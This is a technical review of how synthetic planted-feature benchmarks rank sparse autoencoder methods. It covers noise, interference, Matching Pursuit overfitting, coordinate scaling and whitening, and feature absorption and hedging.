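Researchers use "noise" to mean three different things in planted-feature data. The first is random error that the generator adds to each sample. The second is interference between overlapping planted directions, which makes inactive features look slightly active when another feature is active. The third is the set of planted features that the SAE has no latents for because they are too rare or too numerous.

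| Kind of noise | What a perfect method does | How a worse method can gain explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | leaves it out | by fitting some of the error |
| Interference | reconstructs the active features and keeps the other latents off | by using a wrong direction that overlaps with the right ones |
| Features without latents | represents them if it has enough latents, otherwise leaves them out | by mixing them into latents meant for other features |

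### What explained variance rewards

In an invented example, the planted features contribute a variance of 1 and random error contributes 0.25. Method A reproduces the features perfectly and ignores the error, so it explains 1/1.25 = 80% of the variance. Method B reproduces 95% of the feature variance and 30% of the error, so it explains (0.95 + 0.075)/1.25 = 82% and ranks first. If the designer instead compares both reconstructions with the error-free samples, A scores 100% and B scores 87.5%. The designer already has those samples, so this reversal is easy to avoid.

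Features without latents have a similar effect on SynthSAEBench. By a rough calculation, an SAE that had one latent for each of the 4,096 most frequent features and recovered their coefficients exactly would explain about three-quarters of the variance. Matching Pursuit explained 83.5% at an L0 of 25. The difference is about a third of the variance from the other 12,288 features. An SAE with 4,096 latents can explain this extra variance only by using latents that don't correspond to single planted features.

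SynthSAEBench's ground-truth scores don't penalise an SAE for leaving out features outside its capacity. Chanin uses these features as a negative control, so a good proxy score should not track SAE quality on concepts built from them. Targeted probe perturbation fails this check. When it removed 100 latents, its rank correlation with MCC was +0.75 for features outside the SAE's capacity and only +0.46 for features within it. Chanin suspects that this proxy partly measures how the two groups of features mix.

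### The typical largest overlap

The overlap between two planted directions is their cosine similarity. A direction's squared cosines with D perpendicular axes add up to 1, so for a random direction each averages 1/D. In a large space, the cosine is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance 1/D, and the chance that it exceeds x in size is roughly exp(−Dx²/2). Among N directions, the expected number that overlap with a given one by more than x is therefore about

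N exp(−Dx²/2)

The largest overlap is typically near the value of x at which this number falls to 1:

x ≈ √(2 ln N / D)

This approximation is the same one used for the chance floor in matching, so the largest overlap is again about 0.16 on SynthSAEBench and 0.40 in Korznikov and colleagues' data.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's formula for the largest overlap between directions is missing a factor of 2, as a direct check confirms. Their formula gives 0.11, but under the normal approximation, about 30 of the 16,384 directions should overlap with a given one by more than that. The error doesn't affect the benchmark.

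Overlap depends much less on the number of features than on the number of dimensions. Quadrupling the dimensions halves the overlap, while multiplying the features by 100 raises SynthSAEBench's overlap only from 0.16 to 0.19. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that their benchmark has about as much overlap as a billion features would have in a language model with 2,000 dimensions. The corrected formula gives 0.14 for that language model, close to the benchmark's 0.16, so their estimate holds.

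### Interference from many active features

The largest overlap describes only one pair of directions, but a latent has to cope with all the active features at once. The simplest way to detect feature i is to measure how far the sample extends along its direction:

dᵢ · x = cᵢ + Σ cⱼ(dᵢ · dⱼ), summed over the other active features j

The first term is the coefficient to be detected, and the sum is interference. With k active features and random directions, the interference has a standard deviation of about √(k/D) times the typical strength of a feature. The factor √(k/D) is 0.45 in the data of Korznikov and colleagues and 0.21 on SynthSAEBench.

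This difference strongly affects detection, because any of the thousands of inactive features can give a high reading. Suppose an encoder already has the planted directions and keeps only the highest readings, as many as there are active features on average. In an illustrative calculation, it would keep 20 readings on the constant-frequency data of Korznikov and colleagues, and only six or seven would belong to active features. On SynthSAEBench, it would keep 34, and about 29 to 31 would belong to active features.

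TopK still recovered 99.9% of the planted directions in the more crowded data. An SAE can apparently learn directions almost exactly while misidentifying most of the features in any one sample, because it learns the directions from millions of samples but must detect features from a single one. Scoring firing F1 on this data would probably have produced a much weaker result for TopK.

### How many dimensions recovery needs

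Interference can sometimes be removed by considering all the features together. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, estimates how many dimensions this requires. A method must distinguish between all the possible sets of k active features out of N. The logarithm of the number of such sets grows roughly as k ln(N/k), and the required number of dimensions grows in the same way:

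D ≥ C k ln(N/k)

C is a constant that depends on the data and the method. If C is set to 1, the data of Korznikov and colleagues require 20 × ln(3,200/20) ≈ 101 dimensions and have 100. SynthSAEBench requires 34 × ln(16,384/34) ≈ 210 and has 768.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of dimensions in data without added noise and found that recovery changed sharply when the constant C was about 2. With that value, the two datasets need about 203 and 420 dimensions. SynthSAEBench still has more than enough, but the other dataset has only half of what it needs. If the same constant applies, no standard method could reliably work out which features are active there, even with the true dictionary. The estimate doesn't apply to learning the dictionary itself, so it doesn't account for the SAEs that failed to find the directions.

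The table shows these estimates for both benchmarks and for the smallest and largest versions of SynthSAEBench that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested. All the figures are illustrative calculations. If C is 2, recovery requires a value below 0.5 in the last column.

| Data | Dimensions | Largest overlap | Interference relative to strength | k ln(N/k) / D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | 100 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.01 |
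| SynthSAEBench, smallest | 256 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| SynthSAEBench, standard | 768 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| SynthSAEBench, largest | 1,536 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Having enough dimensions doesn't guarantee that a method will learn the right directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used FISTA, an algorithm that finds each sample's coefficients through repeated small corrections. When FISTA was given the true directions, its coefficients had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the planted ones, for dictionaries of 50 to 10,000 features. When it had to learn the directions as well, the correlation fell to about 0.3 at 10,000 features. SAEs also learned poor directions, and replacing their encoders with FISTA did not help much.

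A likely cause of that decline is the larger number of directions to learn. Overlap can't explain it, because Barin-Pacela and colleagues increased the dimensions in proportion to the features, so the directions overlapped less as the dictionary grew. Having more directions to learn also reversed the ranking of two classifiers on new combinations of familiar features. With up to 500 features, a classifier using the coefficients from FISTA with learned directions beat one using the raw samples, 0.92 to 0.83, but it lost with much larger dictionaries.

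In another noise-free experiment, changing the overlap did not change the ranking. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared a basic SAE with sparse coding, which also solves for each sample's coefficients separately. Sparse coding recovered the coefficients better for essentially every combination of features and dimensions they tried. Its advantage was larger where compressed sensing theory predicts that recovery is possible, which makes sense because extra computation helps only if the sample contains enough information to determine the coefficients.

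Part of that lead may come from the sign of the coefficients. O'Neill and colleagues drew them from a normal distribution centred on zero, and a latent that can't be negative misses half of each feature's firings. An illustrative calculation for their main setting, where three of 16 features are active, gives a correlation of only about 0.73 between the planted coefficient and a non-negative latent that matches the positive firings perfectly. They also prove that an encoder with one linear layer can't recover every sparse sample exactly, even when recovery is possible. The proof supports their explanation but doesn't show how much of the measured gap the encoder causes.

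### How Matching Pursuit exploits overlap

Matching Pursuit tries to remove interference by choosing one latent at a time:

1. Start with the whole sample as the residual, the part still to be explained.
2. Measure how far the residual extends along each direction.
3. Choose the direction with the largest reading and use that reading as the latent's activation.
4. Subtract the chosen direction, multiplied by its activation, from the residual.
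5. Repeat from step 2 until k choices have been made.

If the chosen direction d has length 1, each round changes the squared length of the residual r as follows:

‖r_new‖² = ‖r‖² − (d · r)²

The residual therefore shrinks whenever the reading isn't zero, even if the chosen feature is inactive. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) presents this steady improvement as an advantage of the method. It does help reconstruction, but it also means that a wrong choice always appears to help.

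The invented sample from the first section, (2.6, 0.8), shows how this happens. It equals 2d₁ + d₃, where d₁ = (1, 0) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), while d₂ = (0, 1) is inactive.

| Round | Residual | Readings for d₁, d₂, d₃ | Choice | Squared length left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.6, 0.8) | 2.6, 0.8, 2.2 | d₁ at 2.6 | 0.64 of 7.4 |
| 2 | (0, 0.8) | 0, 0.8, 0.64 | d₂ at 0.8 | 0 |

In the first round, Matching Pursuit chooses the right feature but gives it an activation of 2.6 instead of 2, because d₃ overlaps with d₁. Subtracting 2.6d₁ also removes the part of d₃ that points along d₁, leaving a residual that points exactly along d₂. Matching Pursuit then wrongly chooses d₂, yet the reconstruction is perfect. It never revises an earlier activation. *From Flat to Hierarchical* points out that each new residual is guaranteed to be perpendicular only to the latest feature chosen, whereas the variant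 Orthogonal Matching Pursuit keeps it perpendicular to all the features chosen so far.

Overlap also lets a single latent explain more of the sample. After one round, 9% of the sample's squared length is left, compared with 20% if the three directions were perpendicular and the coefficients were the same. This helps an SAE with fewer latents than features, because latents that overlap with a missing feature can reproduce part of it.

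### Changing the number of dimensions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the effect of overlap by generating versions of SynthSAEBench with 256 to 1,536 dimensions. They trained every SAE variant at an L0 of 25 and used fewer training samples in smaller spaces, where the SAEs have fewer weights. As the number of dimensions decreased and the overlap grew, explained variance fell for every variant except Matching Pursuit. Matching Pursuit's explained variance rose, but its MCC and F1 fell.

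As overlap increases, Matching Pursuit's lead on reconstruction widens while its latents get worse. They worsen by more than the fall in MCC suggests, because a random dictionary's score rises from about 0.11 in the largest space to more than 0.25 in the smallest. The authors conclude that Matching Pursuit overfits the interference.

An illustrative calculation supports this. With 4,096 random directions, the best-fitting wrong one removes about 5% of a random residual's squared length in 256 dimensions, 1.7% in 768 and 0.8% in 1,536. The version of Matching Pursuit in this experiment also always makes its full number of choices. Once it has used a latent for every active feature represented in its dictionary, the remaining choices can only fit the residual.

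The smallest version of the benchmark may also have too few dimensions. With a C of 2, it would need about 420 to make the active features recoverable, and it has 256, so some loss of F1 may be unavoidable for any method. This doesn't explain why Matching Pursuit's reconstruction improves, but it makes the size of its fall in F1 harder to interpret.

The result seems to contradict the theory behind Matching Pursuit SAEs, which predicts that overlap will favour them. Costa and colleagues argue that an encoder that chooses all its latents at once is guaranteed to work only when directions barely overlap. But that guarantee covers the worst case, and random overlaps mostly cancel out. If k features are active, each with strength 1, and no overlap exceeds μ, an active feature's reading is at least 1 − (k − 1)μ and an inactive one's is at most kμ. Active features are certain to have higher readings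 than inactive ones only if μ is below 1/(2k − 1), which is 0.015 for 34 active features. SynthSAEBench's overlaps are ten times larger, yet linear classifiers detect its common features with an F1 of 0.974.

Costa and colleagues cite a guarantee that Matching Pursuit can find the right features among strongly overlapping directions if the overlap is confined to small groups. Random planted directions don't meet this condition, because each overlaps slightly with all the others. Planted hierarchies suit Matching Pursuit better because their overlap does follow groups. In Costa and colleagues' main experiment, on images of handwritten digits, Matching Pursuit reconstructed better than four other SAE variants at every sparsity level. Nobody knows the true features of those images, so the better reconstruction could come from better features or from the kind of overfitting seen on SynthSAEBench.

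### Adding random error

The studies by Korznikov, Chanin, O'Neill, Barin-Pacela and their colleagues all use noiseless samples, so they can't show whether noise would change how the methods rank. Oozeer and colleagues add noise at a fixed signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, which gives the features 100 times the energy of the noise.

A signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels leaves too little error to test robustness. If the error is equally large in every direction, it adds only about 1% to the variance that interference already causes in a latent's reading. To double that variance, the error would need as much energy as the features themselves. A method that reproduced the features perfectly and ignored the error would explain 99% of the variance. BatchTopK explained about as much, though some of its score may come from fitting the error.

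Stronger random error would probably reduce the advantage of iterative methods. Suppose interference and random error each contribute a variance of 1 to a latent's reading, and an iterative method removes 90% of the interference. Without the error, the method would cut the reading's standard deviation by a factor of 3.2. With the error, the factor is only 1.35, because random error can't be inferred from the other features. The lead shrinks but doesn't reverse. For it to reverse, the iterative method would also have to do some harm, for instance by fitting the error in its later choices. The calculation also assumes that the error is independent and equally large in every direction, which is false if the designer stretches some axes afterwards or lets several input variables share the same error.

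*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) varies the amount of Gaussian noise to study the part of a sample that SAEs fail to reconstruct, not to rank SAE variants. It simulates this failure by removing some features from artificial samples, then measures how much of the variance in the removed part a linear prediction can explain. When the samples were built from a trained SAE's directions, the explained variance changed linearly as more features were removed. With 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, it followed a curve with its lowest point in the middle, even without noise. The paper attributes this difference to random vectors being a poor substitute for a language model's activations.

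## The coordinates in which features are planted

Planted directions that a benchmark designer draws at random are random in one particular coordinate system. Stretching some of its axes is reversible, but it changes lengths and angles, and therefore what an SAE learns. Xiao and Wilson study this effect at the output end of a language model, where the model itself stretches the axes.

### Gains and squared error

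A language model ends with a readout, a matrix that turns the final activation vector into one score, or logit, for each possible next word. The readout stretches activation vectors more along some directions than others. The stretching factors, which are the matrix's singular values, are called its gains, and its condition number is the largest gain divided by the smallest. A readout with a condition number of 1 stretches every direction equally.

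Suppose an SAE makes errors e₁ and e₂ along two directions with gains of 100 and 1. After the readout, the squared error is

(100e₁)² + (1e₂)² = 10,000e₁² + e₂²

An SAE trained on the logits can therefore lower its loss by fitting the first direction well and barely fitting the second. This is like weighting features by energy, except that the weights apply to directions in the space.

Xiao and Wilson compare SAEs trained on logits with SAEs trained on the same data after the gains are removed (called "unscaled" coordinates below).

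In principle, an SAE could compensate for the difference. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that after any invertible change of coordinates, matching changes to the encoder and decoder leave every latent's activation unchanged. But only rotations and reflections preserve the squared error of every possible reconstruction. Other coordinate changes can therefore affect which solution has the lowest training loss, even though the same solutions remain available.

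### Planting before and after scaling

The main experiment uses 16 random directions in eight dimensions. Two are active in each sample, and the condition number is always 100. Xiao and Wilson plant the features either before scaling, so that the directions are random in the unscaled coordinates, or after scaling, so that they are random in the logits. For each version, they train TopK SAEs in both coordinate systems, using 12 random seeds. They then convert the learned directions back to the coordinates of the random draw and score them by MCC, using signed cosines.

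| Where the features are planted | SAE trained on unscaled data | SAE trained on scaled data |
|---|---|---|
| Before scaling | 0.8364 | 0.5031 |
| After scaling | 0.4823 | 0.8364 |

The ranking reverses even though the readout is the same and both coordinate systems carry the same information. A third version planted features halfway between the two systems, and training on half-scaled data recovered them best.

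The two scores of 0.8364 are equal by construction, because in both cases the SAEs start from the same weights and train on exactly the samples the designer first drew, in the same order. The finding is that the score drops to about 0.5 when the coordinates don't match. That is roughly what 16 random directions would score, by a rough calculation that is not in the paper.

The reversal follows almost automatically from that drop. In a related experiment in the paper, the gains are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. If the gains here are too, dividing by them stretches the data as unevenly as multiplying by them, with the axes in the opposite order. The order doesn't matter when the planted directions are random, so the two mismatched cases are nearly the same problem. The experiment therefore shows that uneven scaling harms recovery, and the designer's choice of where to plant the features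 determines which method does worse.

### Why uneven scaling harms recovery

Scaling coordinates by different gains can make distinct features nearly parallel. Suppose the gains are 100 and 1, and the two planted features are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), with a cosine similarity of −0.28. Scaling turns them into (60, 0.8) and (60, −0.8), whose cosine similarity is 0.9996. A single latent along (1, 0) then fits both almost perfectly, so learning a separate latent for each would barely improve the fit.

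Xiao and Wilson showed how the damage grows by sweeping over condition numbers. They planted features before scaling and used 20 new seeds, more samples and longer training, so the sweep's scores are not directly comparable with those above.

| Condition number | Recovery from scaled data | Recovery from unscaled data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
| 3 | 0.855 | 0.913 |
| 10 | 0.744 | 0.913 |
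| 30 | 0.633 | 0.913 |
| 100 | 0.506 | 0.913 |

At a condition number of 100, two of the eight dimensions hold about 93% of the variance, and the typical overlap between planted directions rises from 0.35 to about 0.64. Both figures are illustrative calculations from the paper's settings.

#### Scoring also depends on coordinates

In the invented example, the latent along (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.9999 with the first feature in scaled coordinates, but only 0.6 after conversion to unscaled ones. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) describes the general rule that cosine similarity computed after stretching the space measures angle under a different definition of distance. A designer who reports only a cosine score should therefore say which coordinates they used to compute it.

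Firing F1 avoids this problem, because whether a feature is active doesn't depend on the coordinates. Xiao and Wilson found the same reversal by F1 in a separate test with the same condition number and two active features, so the reversal isn't an artefact of cosine scoring. With features planted before scaling, unscaled data scored 0.788 and scaled data 0.378. With features planted after scaling, scaled data scored 0.788 and unscaled data 0.342.

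#### Noise and the training loss

Scaling could also matter because it makes weak directions hard to detect in noise. To test this, Xiao and Wilson added a little noise before scaling, so that the scaling affected signal and noise alike and lost no information. At a condition number of 100, the advantage of unscaled data was 0.403, compared with 0.407 without noise. With noise added after scaling, the advantage rose only to 0.426. By a rough calculation, that noise was about twice as large as the signal in the weakest dimension, so losing information there made little difference to the average.

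The unequal weighting of errors explains part of the gap. Xiao and Wilson ran another 12-seed comparison at the same condition number, in which they kept the scaled inputs but removed the gains from the loss, much as Cui and colleagues reweight an SAE's error by coordinate.

| Training procedure | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Scaled inputs, ordinary loss | 0.484 |
| Scaled inputs, gains removed from the loss | 0.628 |
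| Scaled inputs, gains removed throughout | 0.818 |
| Unscaled inputs, ordinary loss | 0.818 |

Changing only the loss closed about 43% of the gap. The encoder still received stretched inputs, which affect both which latents it selects and how training proceeds. The third procedure removes the gains before the encoder, restores them after the decoder and removes them again when measuring the error. This is mathematically equivalent to training on unscaled data, so getting the same score is a check on the method.

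Some of the remaining gap depends on the training recipe. With a recipe that Xiao and Wilson had not tuned, the advantage of unscaled data halved to 0.166. Using data in the coordinates where the features were planted also doesn't guarantee a better result. They planted all the features before scaling, but when they varied the overlap between features, the number of active features and the learning rate, unscaled data came out ahead in only 10 of 12 settings with a condition number of 100.

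### Forecasting which coordinates win

A condition number can't predict the winner, since the same value goes with both outcomes. Xiao and Wilson therefore tried to forecast the difference in F1 from the training samples, without using the planted features. Their main ingredient is how much the samples overlap with one another:

a = average of (uᵢ · uⱼ)² over all pairs of samples

Here uᵢ is sample i after subtracting the mean and rescaling to length 1. Let c be the value of a for scaled data minus its value for unscaled data, and let ā be the average of the two. The forecast advantage of unscaled data is

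3.63c − 4.85c(K/m) − 6.28cā + 0.003b

where K is the number of latents that may fire, m is the total number of latents, and b is the difference between the logarithms of the two datasets' covariance condition numbers. With two of 16 latents active, the combined coefficient of c is positive whenever ā is below about 0.48. The formula then mostly favours the coordinates in which samples point in more varied directions.

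Xiao and Wilson fixed the formula and made forecasts for 12 new settings, with three seeds each, before training the SAEs. The forecasts were right about the winner in all 36 pairs. Their average error was 0.053, which narrowly missed the target of 0.05 but was far better than the 0.241 from always predicting no difference.

The perfect record comes from a narrow and fairly easy test. The 36 pairs come from only 12 settings, all from one family of generators, and in ten of those settings the features were planted either fully before or fully after scaling. The differences were also large, so most of the signs were clear.

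Whitening was a stronger competitor than either of the forecast's two options. It uses the observed data instead of the readout to decide how to rescale:

z = C^(−1/2)(x − mean)

C is the covariance matrix, which records the variance of each coordinate and the correlations between coordinates. Whitening makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives every direction a variance of 1. *Optimal whitening and decorrelation* (2015) identifies this version, ZCA whitening, as the only one with a symmetric whitening matrix. Other versions, such as PCA whitening, add a rotation.

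ZCA whitening had a higher F1 than the unscaled coordinates in 34 of the 36 pairs. The forecasting formula suggests that coordinates work better when the samples are spread more evenly. If so, whitening should do well wherever the features were planted, because it evens out the spread directly. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, however.

### Error in activations and error in logits

The true features of real language models are unknown, so Xiao and Wilson measured reconstruction instead. They trained SAEs on the final activations of three small models whose readouts have condition numbers of 14 to 79. They used three text collections and two sparsity levels for each model, giving 18 settings. They scored each SAE's reconstructions twice, before and after applying the readout's gains.

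SAEs trained on unscaled data explained more variance in the unscaled space in all 18 settings, and SAEs trained on logits explained more variance in the logits in 17 of the 18. For the model SmolLM2 on one set of texts, the unscaled version explained 0.640 of the variance in the unscaled space, compared with 0.543 for the logit version, and 0.394 of the variance in the logits, compared with 0.413. The preferred coordinates therefore depend on the space in which the error is measured. Someone who wants to preserve the model's predictions has reason to prefer logits, while someone who wants to describe everything in its activations has reason to remove the gains.

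For these readouts, the unscaled coordinates are only a rotation of the model's ordinary activations. Most researchers train SAEs on activations, so they already leave out the gains. In the unscaled space, the proposed coordinates beat ordinary activations by at most 0.012, and in some individual runs ordinary activations did better.

Whitening, the strongest method on the planted data, came last on both measures in all 18 settings. A whitened SAE minimises its error in a third space that neither measure uses, so this result doesn't show that its features were worse.

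Activations can vary much more in some directions than in others, even without a readout. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a single direction can hold up to 99.9% of the variance in a language model's activations. They compared the share of variance that standard and whitened SAEs left unexplained, first in total and then outside that direction.

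| Model | Total, standard | Total, whitened | Outside, standard | Outside, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.43% | 0.49% | 13.7% | 13.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91% | 0.95% | 22.1% | 21.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04% | 0.10% | 32.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.4% | 4.9% | 19.8% | 20.0% |

Whitening gives higher total error in all four models but lower error outside the dominant direction in three of them. The difference is large only for Qwen.

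### Users who do not know the generator

"Train in the coordinates where the features were planted" is no help to someone studying a real model. It isn't even clear that such coordinates exist there. If a sample is a sparse sum of directions, then any linear transformation A gives

Ax = c₁(Ad₁) + c₂(Ad₂) + … + c_N(Ad_N)

with the offset and noise left out. This is again a sparse sum, with the same coefficients and different directions. The only special thing about the generating coordinates in Xiao and Wilson's experiment is that the random directions are spread evenly in them.

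When planted features are spread evenly, the data has roughly equal variance in every direction, which a user can detect. Whitening restores equal variance without any knowledge of the generator, and it gives the same data, up to a rotation, whichever invertible linear scaling was applied beforehand. For data planted this way, a user can therefore get most of the benefit of matching the generator's coordinates without knowing them.

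However, a real model's features may not be spread evenly. Some directions may have little variance because they contain only faint noise, and whitening amplifies them to the same variance as the rest. If 100 of 768 dimensions contained only noise, they would make up 13% of the variance after whitening, however faint the noise was before.

The evidence from language models is mixed. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, whitened the inputs of SAEs on two language models but still measured the training error in the original coordinates. For TopK SAEs, the accuracy of single-latent classifiers rose from 0.754 to 0.809, while explained variance fell from 0.837 to 0.794. In Xiao and Wilson's label-detection test, whitened SAEs usually scored worst. The training error of those SAEs was also measured in whitened coordinates, which may explain some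 of the disagreement.

Forecasting hasn't yet given users a way to choose coordinates either. Xiao and Wilson fitted a second formula to predict which coordinates would give better label detectors and tested it on two new language models. Its average error was 0.017, compared with 0.009 for always predicting no difference, and it favored the wrong coordinates in all four settings where the difference exceeded 0.01.

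Korznikov and colleagues, like Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, train SAEs in the same coordinates they used to draw their random directions, which gives every method an advantage it may not have on a real model. Benchmark designers could remove this advantage by multiplying the finished samples by a stretching matrix, which would not change which features are active. Xiao and Wilson tested only TopK, so it is still unclear whether stretching would also change the ranking of the SAE variants.

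## Hierarchies, clusters and subspaces as the planted truth

Concepts often depend on one another. Every golden retriever is a dog, for example, and some models represent the days of the week in a plane rather than along one direction. When a designer plants structure like this, the same data can fit more than one list of true features, whereas the earlier sections assumed a settled list of directions. The choice of list can decide which SAE wins.

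### One sample, two descriptions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso illustrate the trees in SynthSAEBench with "dog" as the parent and "golden retriever" as its child. The two concepts have separate, nearly perpendicular directions. The child can be active only when its parent is, so every sample with a golden retriever contains both directions. The child's direction therefore represents only what is specific to golden retrievers, beyond being dogs.

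An SAE can describe such a sample with two latents, or with one that points along the sum of the two feature directions. If both features have the same strength, the sum has a cosine of 0.71 with each. If the parent has strength 5 and the child has strength 4, the averages for SynthSAEBench's most common and rarest features, the cosines are 5/√41 = 0.78 with the parent and 4/√41 = 0.62 with the child.

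The single latent is then closer to "dog", although it fires only for golden retrievers. SynthSAEBench's F1 pairs latents with features by direction, so it would score this latent as a dog detector. For example, if dogs appeared in 25% of samples and golden retrievers in 5%, the latent's F1 would be 0.33 as a dog detector and 1 as a golden retriever detector.

### Absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, showed that SAEs tend to learn the single-latent description. They planted four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty. One feature was active in 25% of samples and the others in 5% each. When the features were independent, the SAE learned all four. When one rare feature (the child) could occur only with the common one (the parent), the child's latent learned the sum of the two directions, and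 the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present. They call this feature absorption.

Its proof uses a family of SAEs in which δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). If p and c are the parent and child directions, the weights are:

parent's latent: encoder p − δc, decoder p

child's latent: encoder c, decoder c + δp

When only the parent is active, with strength 1, the two activations are 1 and 0. When both features are active, the activations are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

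(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the total activation falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises, so any L1 penalty favours full absorption. The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer with δ. In an illustrative calculation with that length fixed at 1, the total is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls from 2 to 1.41. BatchTopK has no L1 penalty, but it also absorbed a parent in a similar test with 12 features. Absorption frees a place among the limited number of active latents.

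#### Error or shorter description

Absorption counts as an error only if the designer's list contains p and c. A second list, with p for "dog of no listed breed" and p + c for "golden retriever", generates the same samples when strengths are constant. The table shows how two SAEs score against both lists, using the frequencies above and one-to-one pairing. The figures are illustrative calculations, and both SAEs reconstruct the data perfectly.

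| SAE | Active latents per sample | MCC, first list | F1, first list | MCC, second list | F1, second list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents along p and c | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Latents along p and p + c | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Switching the list of ground-truth features reverses the ranking of methods, and the data don't determine which list is right. The second list scores better on the sparsity objective because it describes the same samples with fewer active latents.

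The argument for calling absorption an error is that it misleads people who interpret latents. Someone who inspects the parent's latent will take it for a dog detector and won't expect it to miss one breed. *A is for Absorption* points out that such gaps matter most when a latent is supposed to track something like deception. The paper also gives some evidence from the language model Gemma-2-2B, where one SAE latent fires on words that start with S but not on "short", which has its own latent. The "short" latent contains a small component of the "starts with S" direction, and when the researchers removed that component, the latent stopped affecting how the model spelled the word. The model therefore seems to use the shared direction for "short" as well, which supports treating "starts with S" as one feature.

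Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, question whether absorption involves a hierarchy at all. They studied the same spelling task in 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B. In almost every case, the absorbing latent's set of words neither contained the parent latent's set nor lay inside it, and about half of its words did not start with the relevant letter. One latent that took over words beginning with "st" also fired on "estanding". They conclude that absorption can be an overlap between the SAE's own concepts. This shows that the latents don't follow the human hierarchy, but it doesn't show which concepts the language model uses.

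A designer can make the data favour the first list by letting the parent's and child's strengths vary independently. One latent then can't reproduce both exactly. When *A is for Absorption* varied the parent's strength slightly, the parent's latent fired alongside the child's as a correction, at 0.22 instead of 1.

On SynthSAEBench, strengths vary too little for this to matter much. In an illustrative calculation with average strengths of 5 and 4.5 and standard deviations of 0.5, a single latent captures over 99% of the pair's energy. This holds with or without parent scaling, which may be why turning scaling off hardly changed the ranking at the recommended width. Absorption would save less if strengths varied much more. That might help explain why Matryoshka lost its lead in MCC when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso widened the spread.

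### Hedging

Absorption requires a separate latent for each feature. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes hedging, which occurs when an SAE has room for only one of the two features and mixes part of the other into that feature's latent. This happens because a slightly wrong direction that covers both features gives a lower squared error than a perfect copy of one.

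In the paper's simplest test, an SAE with a single latent was trained on data containing two perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the latent learned the more frequent one. When the second feature (the child) could occur only with the first (the parent), the latent's cosine with the child was about a quarter of its cosine with the parent. The table shows the best single latent for two settings from the paper. The errors and cosines are illustrative calculations that assume feature strengths of 1 and no decoder offset or sparsity penalty.

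| Parent alone | Parent and child together | Error if the latent copies the parent | Lowest possible error | Best latent's cosine with parent, child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of samples | 10% | 0.100 | 0.070 | 0.96, 0.29 |
| 10% of samples | 30% | 0.300 | 0.046 | 0.76, 0.65 |

In the second setting, the latent with the lowest error matches neither feature at a threshold of 0.8, while a latent with more than six times the error matches the parent perfectly. Adding an L1 penalty does not change which latent minimizes the loss in either setting.

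Correlated features are enough to cause hedging, even without a hierarchy, although a strong L1 penalty can prevent it when the correlation is weak and positive. When two features tend to exclude each other, the latent for the first mixes in a negative amount of the second. SynthSAEBench's trees contain both kinds of dependence.

Making an SAE wider or narrower can't solve both problems, because absorption gets worse with more latents and hedging gets worse with fewer. In SynthSAEBench, training rewards hedging because the recommended SAE is too narrow to hold every planted feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think a good method should learn some features exactly and leave the others out, even though mixing features together would reconstruct the data better. A researcher who wants the best summary of the data in 4,096 directions could reasonably prefer the mixture.

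### Why trees favour Matryoshka

A Matryoshka SAE discourages absorption because its early latents must reconstruct the data without the later ones. Suppose the first group contains only the parent's latent and the full SAE adds the child's. The parent is active alone in 20% of samples and with the child in another 5%. The table compares three solutions in an illustrative calculation that sets all strengths to 1.

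| Solution | Error of the first group | Error of the full SAE | Active latents per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents along p and c | 0.050 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Full absorption | 0.100 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both latents rotated by 7° | 0.041 | 0.003 | 0.30 |

An ordinary SAE minimises only the error of the full SAE, so it can absorb the parent and save an active latent without increasing that error. A Matryoshka SAE adds the error of its first group of latents alone, so absorption raises its loss. But the planted directions don't minimise this total either. The total is lowest when the parent's latent tilts slightly towards the child, because the first group is in effect a very narrow SAE. *Feature Hedging* concludes that Matryoshka SAEs exchange absorption for hedging, and that reweighting the groups' losses can balance the two problems but not remove them.

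Bussmann and colleagues tested a Matryoshka SAE on a small tree of features designed to produce absorption. An SAE with an ordinary loss absorbed the parent features, while the Matryoshka SAE learned directions close to the planted ones, and its parent latents stayed active when their children were present.

SynthSAEBench has much larger trees with up to four levels, and its scores penalise both absorption and hedging. A latent that absorbed a whole path of four equally strong features would have a cosine of only 0.5 with each. To test whether tree shape matters, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried deeper trees, with two children per parent and six levels below each root. Matryoshka still had the best MCC and F1, and Matching Pursuit still had the best reconstruction.

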